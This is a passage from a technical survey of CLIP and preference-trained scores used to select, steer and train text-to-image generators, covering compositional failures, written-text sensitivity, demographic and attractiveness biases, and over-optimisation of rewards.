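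HPSv3 provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Su and colleagues first scored images with the Qwen model before it was trained on human choices, asking it whether the picture was a good image of the caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Training on human choices raised the model's accuracy on ImageReward's preference pairs by 10.2 points, but lowered its average on the eight tests by 12.9 points and its Winoground score by 16.6.

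Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the training pairs, which let a model predict many choices from the images' appearance alone. They tested this on Qwen3-2B, a smaller vision-language model. After training on about 120,000 ImageReward pairs, its average on the eight tests dropped from 85.4% to 78.4%. When they repeated the training with about 37,000 extra pairs, each consisting of one picture with a correct and an incorrect caption, the average was 85.3%. Accuracy on human preferences was 66.3% with or without the extra pairs.

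Human feedback makes a reward model worse at checking content when the preference pairs allow the model to ignore content, but developers can correct this with data that requires no new votes. Su and colleagues note that the same kind of pair would work for training dual encoders like CLIP, but they did not try it.

### Captions as bags of words

Thrush and colleagues give the example of two captions made of the same words, one about a tree inside a shopping cart and the other about a cart inside a tree. A text encoder that added up one vector for each word would give both captions the same embedding, and so the same cosine with every picture, and its accuracy on such pairs could not exceed 50%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued in 2022 that CLIP and similar models behave much like this, treating a caption as an unordered bag of words.

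CLIP's 55.4% on Winoground fits this account. The test has 800 images. If Su and colleagues used all of them, the sampling error is about 3.5 points and CLIP is only slightly better than a pure bag of words.

*Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou, 2024) shows the same behaviour in examples that change one colour word in a caption. For a picture of a boy with a blue baseball bat, CLIPScore was 0.759 with "blue" and 0.812 with "green". For a bird with red wings and a yellow bill, it rose from 0.729 to 0.742 when the caption called the bill red. For another bird, with white wings and an orange bill, it rose from 0.712 to 0.747 when the caption called the bill white. In both bird examples, the wrong colour was present elsewhere on the bird, so a score that only checked whether the words fit the picture would not detect the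 mistake. These examples were selected as illustrations, and CLIP's 85.4% on replaced words suggests that such reversals are a minority.

Some of the evidence for the bag-of-words account is weaker than it looks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases, but it uses fixed rules to generate the incorrect captions. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) recount in *BiVLC* that many of these captions are ungrammatical or nonsensical, and that text-only models, which never see the picture, beat the best image-text models on ARO. Because these flaws make the right caption easier to find, a good result on ARO proves little, but a poor result still counts against a model.

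Miranda and colleagues cite a count in which only 171 of Winoground's 400 examples test how words combine. Many of the others require common sense or the ability to spot small, blurred objects, so CLIP may fail on them for reasons unrelated to how words combine.

CLIP also scores 71.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps, whereas a strict bag-of-words model would score 50% if the captions contained exactly the same words. This agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, although cosine similarity uses little of it.

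Negation is a related difficulty that none of the eight tests covers. In "a street with no cars", only the word "no" shows that cars are unwanted, while "cars" fits pictures full of traffic. People also seldom write captions about what a photo leaves out, so CLIP has had few examples to learn from. On the negation test that Kang and colleagues used, both CLIP and their more elaborate scoring network were right less than half the time. CLIP is therefore a poor reward for prompts that exclude something.

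### Two pictures for one caption

All these tests compare captions, but a reward has to compare images for one prompt. Researchers mostly vary the caption because it is much easier to write a wrong caption than to make an image with exactly one error.

Miranda and colleagues took the wrong captions from SugarCrepe and used SDXL-DPO, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on the Pick-a-Pic preferences, to generate four images for each. Annotators chose the best image or rejected all four, and a second round removed cases where the new image also fitted the original caption. Only 39% of the cases remained, 2,933 in total. Each consists of a COCO photo, a generated image and two captions.

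A model passes the caption test if it picks the right caption for each of the two images, and the image test if it picks the right image for each of the two captions. A model that guesses passes each test 25% of the time.

| | Right captions | Right images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, trained further on COCO | 82.8% | 63.9% | 61.0% |
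| VQAScore, 11 billion parameters | 86.2% | 81.9% | 76.5% |

People find the two tests about equally easy, but CLIP scores 23 points lower on the one that involves picking images than on the other. The gap is much smaller for VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the picture shows the text and uses the probability of a "Yes" answer as the score.

Simple algebra shows what the gap means. Each case has four scores, since each of the two images can go with each of the two captions. Three quantities describe how they differ:

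a = half the difference between the two images' average scores

b = half the difference between the two captions' average scores

d = half the amount by which the correct pairings outscore the wrong ones on average

The model then picks the right caption for both images exactly when d > |b|, and the right image for both captions exactly when d > |a|.

For example, suppose the photo scores 0.31 with its own caption and 0.29 with the generated picture's caption, while the generated picture scores 0.27 with its own caption and 0.25 with the photo's. Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the model passes the caption test. But the photo scores higher than the generated picture with the generated picture's caption, 0.29 against 0.27, so the model fails the image test. Here d is 0.01 and a is 0.02.

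CLIP's lower result on images therefore means that a is often too large. One image scores higher than the other whatever the caption, and this difference outweighs the evidence about which caption fits. Caption tests can't detect the problem because they keep the image fixed, so its general score cancels out. They measure whether CLIP gives the wrong caption a lower score, but not whether it gives the correct image a higher score when the two images differ in other ways.

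The image test may exaggerate the problem for best-of-n selection because it always compares a photograph with a generated picture, and CLIP may score one kind higher in general. Images from one generator are more alike, so *a* should usually be smaller, although *d* may be smaller too.

Some evidence suggests that better performance on captions carries over to images. Su and colleagues tested their two versions of Qwen3-2B on MJ-Bench, in which people have labelled which of two generated images better fits a prompt. The version trained with the extra caption pairs agreed with those labels 68.0% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the version trained on preferences alone. On prompts about counting, the figures were 75.0% and 66.1%. Nobody has shown the same connection for CLIP itself.

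Miyamoto and colleagues also kept the text fixed and added blur, noise or compression damage to the pictures. CLIPScore failed to track the loss of quality in their examples. They report no statistics, but the result fits the theory that damage lowers an ideal contrastive score only if it changes the caption people would write.

### Words written inside the picture

Visible writing in an image has an unusually large effect on the CLIP score. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined almost two billion image-text pairs from the English part of LAION-5B. They found visible writing in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all images, the writing contained at least one word of the caption. Book covers, posters and advertisements are typical examples.

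The researchers then painted over the writing with colours from the surrounding area and measured the score again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. As a control, they painted over similar areas chosen without regard to where the writing was.

| Images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| With writing, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Words from the caption removed | 0.299 |
| Control areas removed | 0.334 |
| Without any writing | 0.322 |

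Removing the words in a picture that repeat its caption lowers the cosine similarity between the two by 0.037. Because CLIP multiplies the cosine by 100, this reduces the odds of a match by a factor of about 40. The control, which damages the picture without removing these words, lowers the cosine by only 0.002, so the larger drop comes from losing the words rather than from the damage.

The effect is probably smaller on ordinary images. LAION filtered its image-caption pairs by CLIP score, and some must have passed because of writing in the images. In CC12M, a dataset built without CLIP, 6.2% of the caption words appear as text in the image, compared with 15.4% in the LAION data.

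But an image that contains only writing can still get a high score. When Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds, the average cosine similarity between the image and the word was 0.317, close to the average for real images without writing. Scores for different texts are hard to compare, but the result shows that CLIP can match a word to its spelling without a picture of the thing. The OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's data scored 0.368 on the same images. LAION filtered that data with CLIP, which may have strengthened this tendency.

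Even an ideal contrastive score would rise when "tomato soup" is printed on a picture, because web pictures with those words printed on them are more likely to have them in their captions. This becomes a problem when the score is used as a reward. A user who asks for a bowl of tomato soup doesn't usually want a label, but printing the prompt on the picture could raise the score more than improving the soup. The same sensitivity is useful when the prompt asks for a poster with certain words.

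Changing the training data can reduce the effect. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP on 100 million LAION pairs without detectable writing in the images, and the average score for rendered words fell to 0.163. The model's average accuracy over 38 standard tests was 44.3%, against 52.5% for OpenAI's model, but it had a quarter as many training pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from removing the writing.

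### Race and gender

Some audits vary a feature of the people pictured that should not affect the score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses three collections of images grouped into matched sets. Within each set, the people differ in race or gender, but the rest of the scene is nearly the same. The prompts describe a personal quality or an occupation and don't mention race or gender. The audit compares the scores of different images for the same prompt, which is also how a reward is used.

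For each reward model, prompt and collection, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

If the score depended on neither feature, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would be zero. The researchers also ranked the images in each set and averaged the ranks by race.

CLIP generally ranked photos of Black people last. ImageReward and HPS, which were trained on human choices, had a stronger racial bias, ranking photos of White people first and Asian people last. The order was the same even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so a higher score did not simply mean a more flattering association.

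The largest gender differences came mostly from prompts that mention an occupation. In line with United States employment statistics, the reward models tended to give men higher scores for jobs that mostly men do and women higher scores for jobs that mostly women do. For CLIP, theory predicts something similar even if the encoders make no errors. If most web photos with "nurse" in the caption show women, a photo of a woman is more likely to have that caption, so its ideal score is higher. However, the reward models also gave men higher scores for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not happen.

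Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details, so the regression may attribute a little of the effect of these details to race or gender.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested what happens when software raises the score. They started from pictures of people of different races and genders in 15 occupations, and used prompts that specified neither race nor gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". The software repeatedly adjusted the noise from which the generator made each picture, in the direction that increased the score.

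With CLIP as the reward, more than 26% of the images that a classifier had labelled female became male, and 36.2% of those labelled non-White became White, although the prompt gave no reason for the change in race. ImageReward changed more than 39% of the female images to male and 76.1% of the non-White images to White. HPS changed 89.2% of the non-White images to White. CLIP changed race less often than these two rewards, which were trained on human feedback.

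Two features of the experiment make the exact percentages uncertain. First, the classifier itself used CLIP embeddings, comparing each picture with the average embedding of real people who had stated their race and gender. Optimising for CLIP might therefore change the embedding more than the visible person. Second, the researchers had to search for noise that would make the generator produce, say, an Asian woman when the prompt said only "doctor", so part of the drift may be a return to what the generator usually makes. But when they lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White people mostly remained non-White, which suggests that the drift depends on the direction of the reward and not only on disturbing the noise.

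Bias in the score also affects which images later models learn from. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a common filter that keeps the 30% of web image-text pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The filter discarded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data related to Western countries. The discarded pairs may also have had worse captions, so this is not a controlled test. But it shows that the score's biases can reach a generator through its training data before anyone uses CLIP as a reward.

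### Attractive faces

Human feedback introduces a bias of its own. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs. People tended to rank the real photo they found more attractive above the other, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

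To see whether reward models share this tendency, Mannering and colleagues took 100 photos of faces and used an editing model to change 40 attributes, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" or "attractive", one at a time. They made each edit at four random strengths per photo, which gave 16,000 images. The caption was always "a photo of a face". They calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score.

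| Reward | Strongest correlate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| CLIP | heavy makeup | −0.33 |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five models trained on human preferences. It was not among the top five for CLIP, so its correlation there was at most 0.27 in either direction. PickScore and several of the others began as CLIP models, so they must have acquired most of this bias from people's choices.

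CLIP's own pattern concerns gender. Its score fell with heavy makeup (−0.33), lipstick (−0.31) and necklaces (−0.27), and rose with bushy eyebrows (0.33) and with edits that made the face more male (0.28). This matches the drift from female to male that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. The pattern may arise because people tend to mention makeup or jewellery in a caption, or call the person a woman, so the plain caption "a photo of a face" is less likely for such a picture. Using CLIP instead of a reward trained on human choices weakens the preference for attractive faces but leaves a preference for male ones.

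The editing model can't always change only one attribute. Adding makeup may also make a face look more feminine or change the quality of the image, so the correlations don't separate these causes. For HPSv3, Mannering and colleagues repeated the test on unedited photographs with existing attractiveness ratings and still found a correlation of 0.35. They did not report this check for CLIP.

ImageReward suggests that the human bias depends partly on how developers ask for feedback. Its annotators were told to judge prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with attractiveness. That correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each face. Developers who collect votes can therefore reduce the bias through their instructions. CLIP learned its preference for male faces from web images and captions,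 so removing that preference would require different training data or correcting the score afterward.

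## Choosing and steering images with the score, generator unchanged

CLIP can improve a generator's images without retraining the generator. The simplest way is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest CLIP score. A program can also change an image by trial and error until its score rises, or use the score's gradient to find changes that will raise it. Since the generator's weights stay fixed, any change in the images comes from the score and the search.

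### Picking one image from several

OpenAI used best-of-n selection with CLIP for DALL-E, the image generator it announced alongside CLIP in January 2021. It generated 512 images per prompt and showed those with the highest CLIP scores. On two automatic measures of image quality, the benefit levelled off at around 32 images per prompt. OpenAI's human raters compared the selected images only with those of an older generator, so their votes don't show how much the selection contributed.

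Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is What You Read?*, measured that contribution directly. They took Stable Diffusion images made for COCO captions and for DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and ranked the images for each prompt with several scores. The table gives the human-rated quality of the top-ranked images, where "quality" means how well an image matched its prompt, because raters judged whether it showed every detail of the text correctly.

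| Prompts | Stable Diffusion | Random choice | CLIP | Fine-tuned PaLI | VQ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.4 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| COCO | 2.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| DrawBench | 1.4 | 66.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| DrawBench | 2.1 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 |

Yarom and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI, a vision-language model with 17 billion parameters, on 110,000 image-text pairs labelled as matching or not. VQ² generates questions about the details in the prompt, uses PaLI without that fine-tuning to judge whether the image confirms each detail, and averages the probabilities of "yes".

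CLIP improved on a random choice in all four rows, by 11.4 points on average. VQ² gained 19.3 points, so CLIP achieved about 60% of that gain with a small fraction of the computation. PaLI's lead over CLIP ranges from 13.6 points to zero, so any single row is weak evidence. PaLI also had an advantage on COCO, because its training data included generated images for other COCO captions.

Like CLIP, VQ² was trained without human ratings of generated images, so human feedback can't explain its lead over CLIP. The lead more likely comes from using a much larger model and checking the prompt one detail at a time.

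The same study shows why a weak result across prompts doesn't rule out useful selection. On the generated COCO images, CLIP scored a matching image-text pair above a mismatched pair only 58.8% of the time. That test compares pairs with different prompts, and CLIP scores naturally fall in different ranges for different prompts. Best-of-n selection compares images for one prompt, so those differences cancel out.

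In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) selected from a larger pool of 100 images per prompt, generated by SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They compared CLIPScore with VQAScore, several rewards trained on human choices, and their own CycleReward. To train CycleReward, they had a vision-language model describe each image and treated the image whose description was closest to the prompt as preferred.

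Across the six categories of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts about attributes and relations, ImageReward gave the most balanced improvement. A version of CycleReward, which like CLIPScore needs no human votes, did almost as well and outperformed CLIPScore. VQAScore was best at positions. Bahng and colleagues also shrank 512-pixel images and found that none of the scores changed much until the images were smaller than 128 pixels. Selecting by CLIP therefore does little to favour the sharper of two otherwise similar pictures.

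How much CLIP helps probably depends on what the prompt asks for. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic metrics with human ratings of how well images from six generation methods matched their prompts. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Prompts about | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
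| Shape | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Position in the picture | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Position in depth | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Number of objects | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Other relations | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Several of these at once | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

CLIP was never among the three best metrics, but it beat PickScore in seven of the eight categories. This agrees with earlier evidence that training CLIP on human choices can weaken its ability to measure how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP's 0.37 on positions is surprisingly high for a model that fails controlled tests of position. A likely reason is that many of the poorly rated images lack one of the objects, which CLIP can detect.

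Recent search studies still use CLIPScore, alongside other verifiers. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) ranks the candidates separately by CLIPScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, then keeps the image with the best average rank. Averaging ranks avoids having to convert the three scores to a common scale. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) includes CLIPScore in a larger set of verifiers as a fast check of how well an image matches the prompt.

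### Evolving drawings with a judge trained on ALIGN's data

Best-of-n can only choose among images the generator produces. In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021) instead built pictures from random strokes, using only a dual encoder's cosine score to judge them. This DeepMind study offers rare evidence about ALIGN's data as the basis for a reward.

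Fernando and colleagues trained their own judge from scratch on ALIGN's data, with the same contrastive loss and batch size but different encoders. Its image encoder was an NFNet-F0 instead of the ALIGN paper's EfficientNet-L2, and its text encoder was a six-layer transformer with 80 million parameters instead of BERT-Large. They also tried CLIP and other dual encoders as judges but did not compare them systematically.

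Each drawing has a "genotype", which consists of a list of vectors and the weights of small recurrent networks that turn those vectors into strokes. The program starts with a population of random genotypes and then runs 100,000 tournaments. In each one it

1. picks two genotypes and draws both pictures;
2. scores each picture against the text, for example "tiger in the jungle";
3. overwrites the lower-scoring genotype with a mutated copy of the higher-scoring one.

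The method uses only the order of the two scores, so it needs no gradient. In its final form, a top-level network places objects and lower-level networks draw their strokes, so a mutation can move a whole object. Many of the results are recognisable, including apples, pineapples and flocks of birds.

The score failed most clearly when the program could set individual pixels. Evolution then found images that scored highly but looked nothing like the text to a human. To limit this, Fernando and colleagues applied a random projective transformation before each scoring, which distorts the picture as if seen from another angle. A picture of a tiger still looks like a tiger after this distortion, but a pixel pattern that exploits a quirk of the encoder may no longer score highly. The researchers kept this step for all their later drawing methods.

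Restricting the program to strokes did not entirely remove the problem. In an early run for the title "scream", without the transformations, the picture soon resembled a scream, but the likeness then faded while the score kept rising. In another test, the researchers removed marks from a drawing of an apple to see which ones supported its score. Two purple marks with no obvious connection to an apple were important to the score.

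Starting evolution from the highest-scoring random drawings also made the final results worse. A few trivial features, such as curves instead of straight lines, were enough for a high initial score, and selecting for them reduced the variety that evolution needed later.

The study has no human ratings, so it can't show how often the drawings succeeded. Fernando, who also works as an artist, recalls being disappointed most of the time. The scoring model also had social biases like those found in controlled tests of CLIP. Most of the people in the pictures evolved for "self-portrait" were white men.

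### Sending the gradient into a generator

A mutation is a guess, and most guesses don't help. The gradient shows how to change every number at once. Suppose a generator G makes the image x = G(z) from a latent vector z, a list of numbers that determines what the image will be. The chain rule then gives

∂score/∂z = ∂score/∂x · ∂x/∂z

The first factor is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and the second is how the pixels change with z. A program moves z a small step along the combined gradient, generates the image again and repeats, often hundreds of times.

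In early 2021, Ryan Murdoch's Big Sleep connected CLIP in this way to BigGAN, a generator trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. BigGAN accepts a category rather than a sentence, so only CLIP linked the text to the picture. VQGAN-CLIP, by Katherine Crowson and others, uses a generator that represents an image as a grid of codes, each standing for a small region. VQGAN-CLIP adjusts the grid but not the decoder that turns it into pixels.

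VQGAN-CLIP scores many randomly cropped and distorted copies of the picture and averages the results, for the same reason that Fernando and colleagues distorted theirs. Searching over z is a second safeguard, because the generator can't easily produce many of the pixel patterns that could fool CLIP. This protection is partial, since a generator can still make strange pictures from unusual latent vectors.

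### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

Diffusion models can use the score earlier, at every denoising step. OpenAI tested this in December 2021 with a generator called GLIDE. Ordinary CLIP was trained only on clean images, so its gradient is a poor guide halfway through sampling, when the image is still full of noise. OpenAI therefore trained versions of CLIP on images with added noise. At each step, the sampler used the gradient of the score between the noisy image and the prompt to move the image closer to the prompt.

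The alternative was classifier-free guidance, which needs no second model. The generator makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. GLIDE's human raters preferred images made with classifier-free guidance to those made with CLIP guidance, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption. But CLIP guidance reached higher CLIP scores at similar image quality, as measured automatically. OpenAI suspected that CLIP guidance achieved this by exploiting errors in CLIP.

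In theory, the two methods pursue the same goal. For a noisy image x and a prompt c, the difference between the generator's two predictions approximates, up to a scale factor, the gradient of

log p(x | c) − log p(x)

An ideal contrastive score trained on noisy images, divided by the temperature, equals this same quantity plus a constant. With perfect networks and matching scales, CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance would therefore push the image in the same direction. The raters' preference must come from imperfections in the networks or from the guidance strengths OpenAI chose. The generator probably estimated the difference better than CLIP, because OpenAI had trained the generator to predict every detail of an image and CLIP only to tell matching captions from others.

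### Optimising the starting noise

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient to adjust the noise from which a diffusion model starts. It uses generators that turn noise into an image in a single step, because in an ordinary diffusion model the gradient has to pass back through dozens of steps, where it can vanish or explode. DOODL, an earlier method, took about 20 minutes to optimise one image with CLIP in this way. ReNO takes about 10 seconds with CLIP alone.

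For noise ε with d entries, prompt c and generator G, ReNO maximises

Σ λᵢ rᵢ(G(ε, c), c) + 0.01 × K(ε), where K(ε) = (d − 1) log |ε| − |ε|²/2

The first part of ReNO's objective is a weighted sum of rewards. The second part, K, keeps the length of the noise vector ε close to what random sampling would give. K is highest when |ε| equals √(d − 1), which is about 128 for SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 16,384 noise values. ReNO takes 50 gradient steps and returns the image with the highest reward it found.

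Eyring and colleagues tested CLIP and three rewards trained on human choices, separately and together. In the first three columns below, a model that answers questions about the image scores whether objects have the right colour, shape and texture. The last column gives the average score from LAION's aesthetic predictor.

| Reward used with SD-Turbo | Colour | Shape | Texture | Predicted aesthetics |
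|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All except CLIP | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

CLIP alone improved the match with the prompt more than PickScore did and about as much as HPSv2, but it also caused the largest drop in predicted aesthetics. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on human choices, so the main effect of that fine-tuning was to preserve how the images look.

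ImageReward was clearly the best single reward for attributes. The test may favour it, though, because ImageReward and the question-answering model that graded the images are both built on BLIP and may share some errors.

CLIP added almost nothing to the other three rewards. Adding it to PickScore alone raised the texture score from 0.624 to 0.674, but ImageReward already covered most of what CLIP could contribute. In a separate test, Eyring and colleagues optimised the other rewards without CLIP, and the CLIP score still rose for 80% of SD-Turbo's images.

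In a smaller experiment, with 50 prompts per category, optimising CLIP alone produced higher CLIP scores than optimising all four rewards, but the images matched their prompts less well. The average CLIP score rose from 0.362 to 0.483 with CLIP alone and to 0.437 with all four rewards. Colour accuracy was 70.1% with CLIP alone and 82.1% with all four.

In 77% of comparisons, people preferred the images SD-Turbo made with ReNO and the four-reward mixture to those it made without ReNO. Eyring and colleagues did not run this test with CLIP alone, so we can infer little from it about CLIP's own contribution.

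Kasaei and colleagues later replaced CLIP and PickScore with two metrics based on questions about the image, and also changed how the gradients are combined. On 200 prompts, human ratings of prompt match for SD-Turbo were 0.46 without optimisation, 0.62 with ReNO and 0.67 with the new version. Running the new version from five starting noises and keeping the best result raised the rating to 0.75. A single gradient search often stays close to its first image, so an object missing at the start may never appear.

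### How strongly each search tests the score

Best-of-n selection limits the damage a faulty score can do, because it can make any particular image at most n times as likely as before. If one image in 1,000 has a quirk that always gets the highest score, an image with that quirk is chosen whenever the pool contains one, which happens 0.4% of the time with four images, 9.5% with 100 and 40% with 512.

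Gradient search has no such limit, because it can construct noise that random sampling would practically never produce. ReNO's penalty controls only the length of the noise vector, and a vector of normal length can still point in a very unusual direction. ReNO's small number of steps and its use of several rewards add some protection. Evolution over single pixels has the most freedom, because no generator restricts what the picture can look like.

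The results roughly follow this order. People judged that images selected with CLIP matched their prompts better. Optimising noise for CLIP improved prompt match as measured by another model, but it lowered the images' scores on LAION's aesthetic predictor. Evolving pixels to raise a similar encoder's score produced images that people couldn't recognise. The studies used different encoders and measures of success, so they can't show exactly where the harm begins.

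A score trained on human feedback can still be over-optimised, even when it is used only to select images. *Flash-BoN* (2026) reports that images selected with ImageReward tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. Their average ImageReward score jumped from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed nearly flat. Images selected with HPSv3 or VQAScore reached ImageReward scores of only about 0.65 and 0.59, respectively. Much of the 1.22 therefore reflected biases specific to ImageReward rather than qualities that the other two scores also reward.

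A better reward model can improve results more than a stronger search method. Su and colleagues tested plain best-of-50 selection on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects, colours, counts and positions. With their reward, trained on human preferences and extra caption pairs, SD-Turbo reached 64.5% and FLUX.1-schnell 78.1%. In Eyring and colleagues' tests, the same two generators scored 49% and 64% on their own, and 62% and 72% after 50 steps of ReNO with its four rewards. The settings may differ between the two studies, but both methods generate about 50 images per prompt, and selection needs no gradients.

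## Training the generator to raise the score

Selection and search must start again for every new picture. Training the generator's weights takes more computation at the start, but the trained generator should then produce higher-scoring images on the first attempt. The CLIP score can be used with training methods that need its gradient, methods that need only its value, and methods that need only its ranking of two images.

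### Sending the gradient into the weights

The gradient that ReNO uses to adjust the starting noise can also adjust the generator's weights. Passing it back through dozens of denoising steps is again unstable, and it also takes a great deal of memory. Two methods from 2023 therefore use only the end of the process. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, runs the sampler without tracking gradients until a late step t. The network then estimates the finished image in one jump:

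x₀ ≈ (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t

Here x_t is the noisy image, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and α_t and σ_t are the known amounts of image and noise at that step. The reward model scores the resulting image estimate, and the gradient passes back through this one prediction. DRaFT instead runs the last few sampling steps in full and passes the gradient back through them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that DRaFT's training becomes unstable beyond five steps.

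Both methods mainly train the late steps, when the layout has already settled. This suits a CLIP reward poorly, because CLIP is best at detecting what a picture contains, and the early steps largely determine that.

Shen and colleagues developed Direct-Align, which trains the early steps too. The program adds known noise to a finished image. The network predicts only a small part of that noise, and the program removes the rest. Even when the noisy image is 95% noise, this recovers the coarse structure of the picture well enough to score it.

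Methods that use the score's gradient learn quickly. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, and saw visible changes within 30 steps. GRPO, which uses only the value of the score, needed more than 100.

### Policy gradients and one step of GRPO

DDPO, also from 2023, treats each denoising step as a choice. The network takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its output sets the centre of a bell curve from which the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image. Because the curve is known, the program can calculate how probable the drawn image was and change the weights to make the same choice more or less likely. Only the final picture receives a reward. If the reward is high, training makes all the choices that led to that picture more likely. DDPO does not need the gradient of the reward, so any program that returns a number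 can supply it.

The usual samplers for flow models such as FLUX are deterministic, which leaves nothing to choose between. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, add random noise at each step and correct the direction of the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. They combine this with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from the training of language models. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and compares every image with the group's average:

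advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, with CLIP scores of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. The mean is 0.33. The deviations from the mean are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so the standard deviation is √(0.002/4), or 0.0224. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The scores span only 0.06, but the advantages are as large as they would be for any other reward with the same relative spacing. Multiplying all four scores by 100 or adding a constant to them doesn't change the advantages, so the modality gap and the different score ranges of different prompts don't affect them.

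The training step then uses these advantages. For every denoising step of every image, let ρ be the probability of the sampler's choice under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where "clip" limits ρ to the given range. For the fourth image, raising ρ above 1 increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, after which there is nothing more to gain. For the first image, lowering ρ pays until it reaches 1 − ε. Xue and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, so each round moves the generator only slightly.

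Xue and colleagues generate 12 images for each of 32 prompts per round. All 12 start from the same noise. Each image's advantage applies to all of its denoising steps, and the program trains on a random 60% of those steps. They leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator because it made little difference in their runs. Clipping limits how much the generator changes in one round, but nothing limits the total change over hundreds of rounds.

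A drawback of normalisation is that scores of 0.3300, 0.3302, 0.3304 and 0.3306 give exactly the same advantages as the four scores above, even though differences that small are probably noise. In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such small differences are common late in denoising. When they added randomness only at a late step, the resulting images' CLIP scores varied about as little as if they had added 10% random noise to one finished picture.

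Training on such steps raises the score less. Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX with HPS-v2.1, a later version of the preference-trained HPSv2, as the reward. Training on the first eight of 16 steps raised FLUX's score from 0.311 to 0.391, while training on the last eight raised it only to 0.357.

### Why a higher CLIP score proves little

With CLIP as the only reward, DanceGRPO raised the average CLIP score of Stable Diffusion from 0.363 to 0.421. In the same comparison, ReFL reached 0.418, DDPO 0.381 and an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) 0.367.

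These figures show which method is best at raising the score, but they don't show that the pictures improved. CLIP supplies both the training goal and the measurement, so any error in CLIP that training exploits also raises the measured score. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the same error can raise the score for every prompt.

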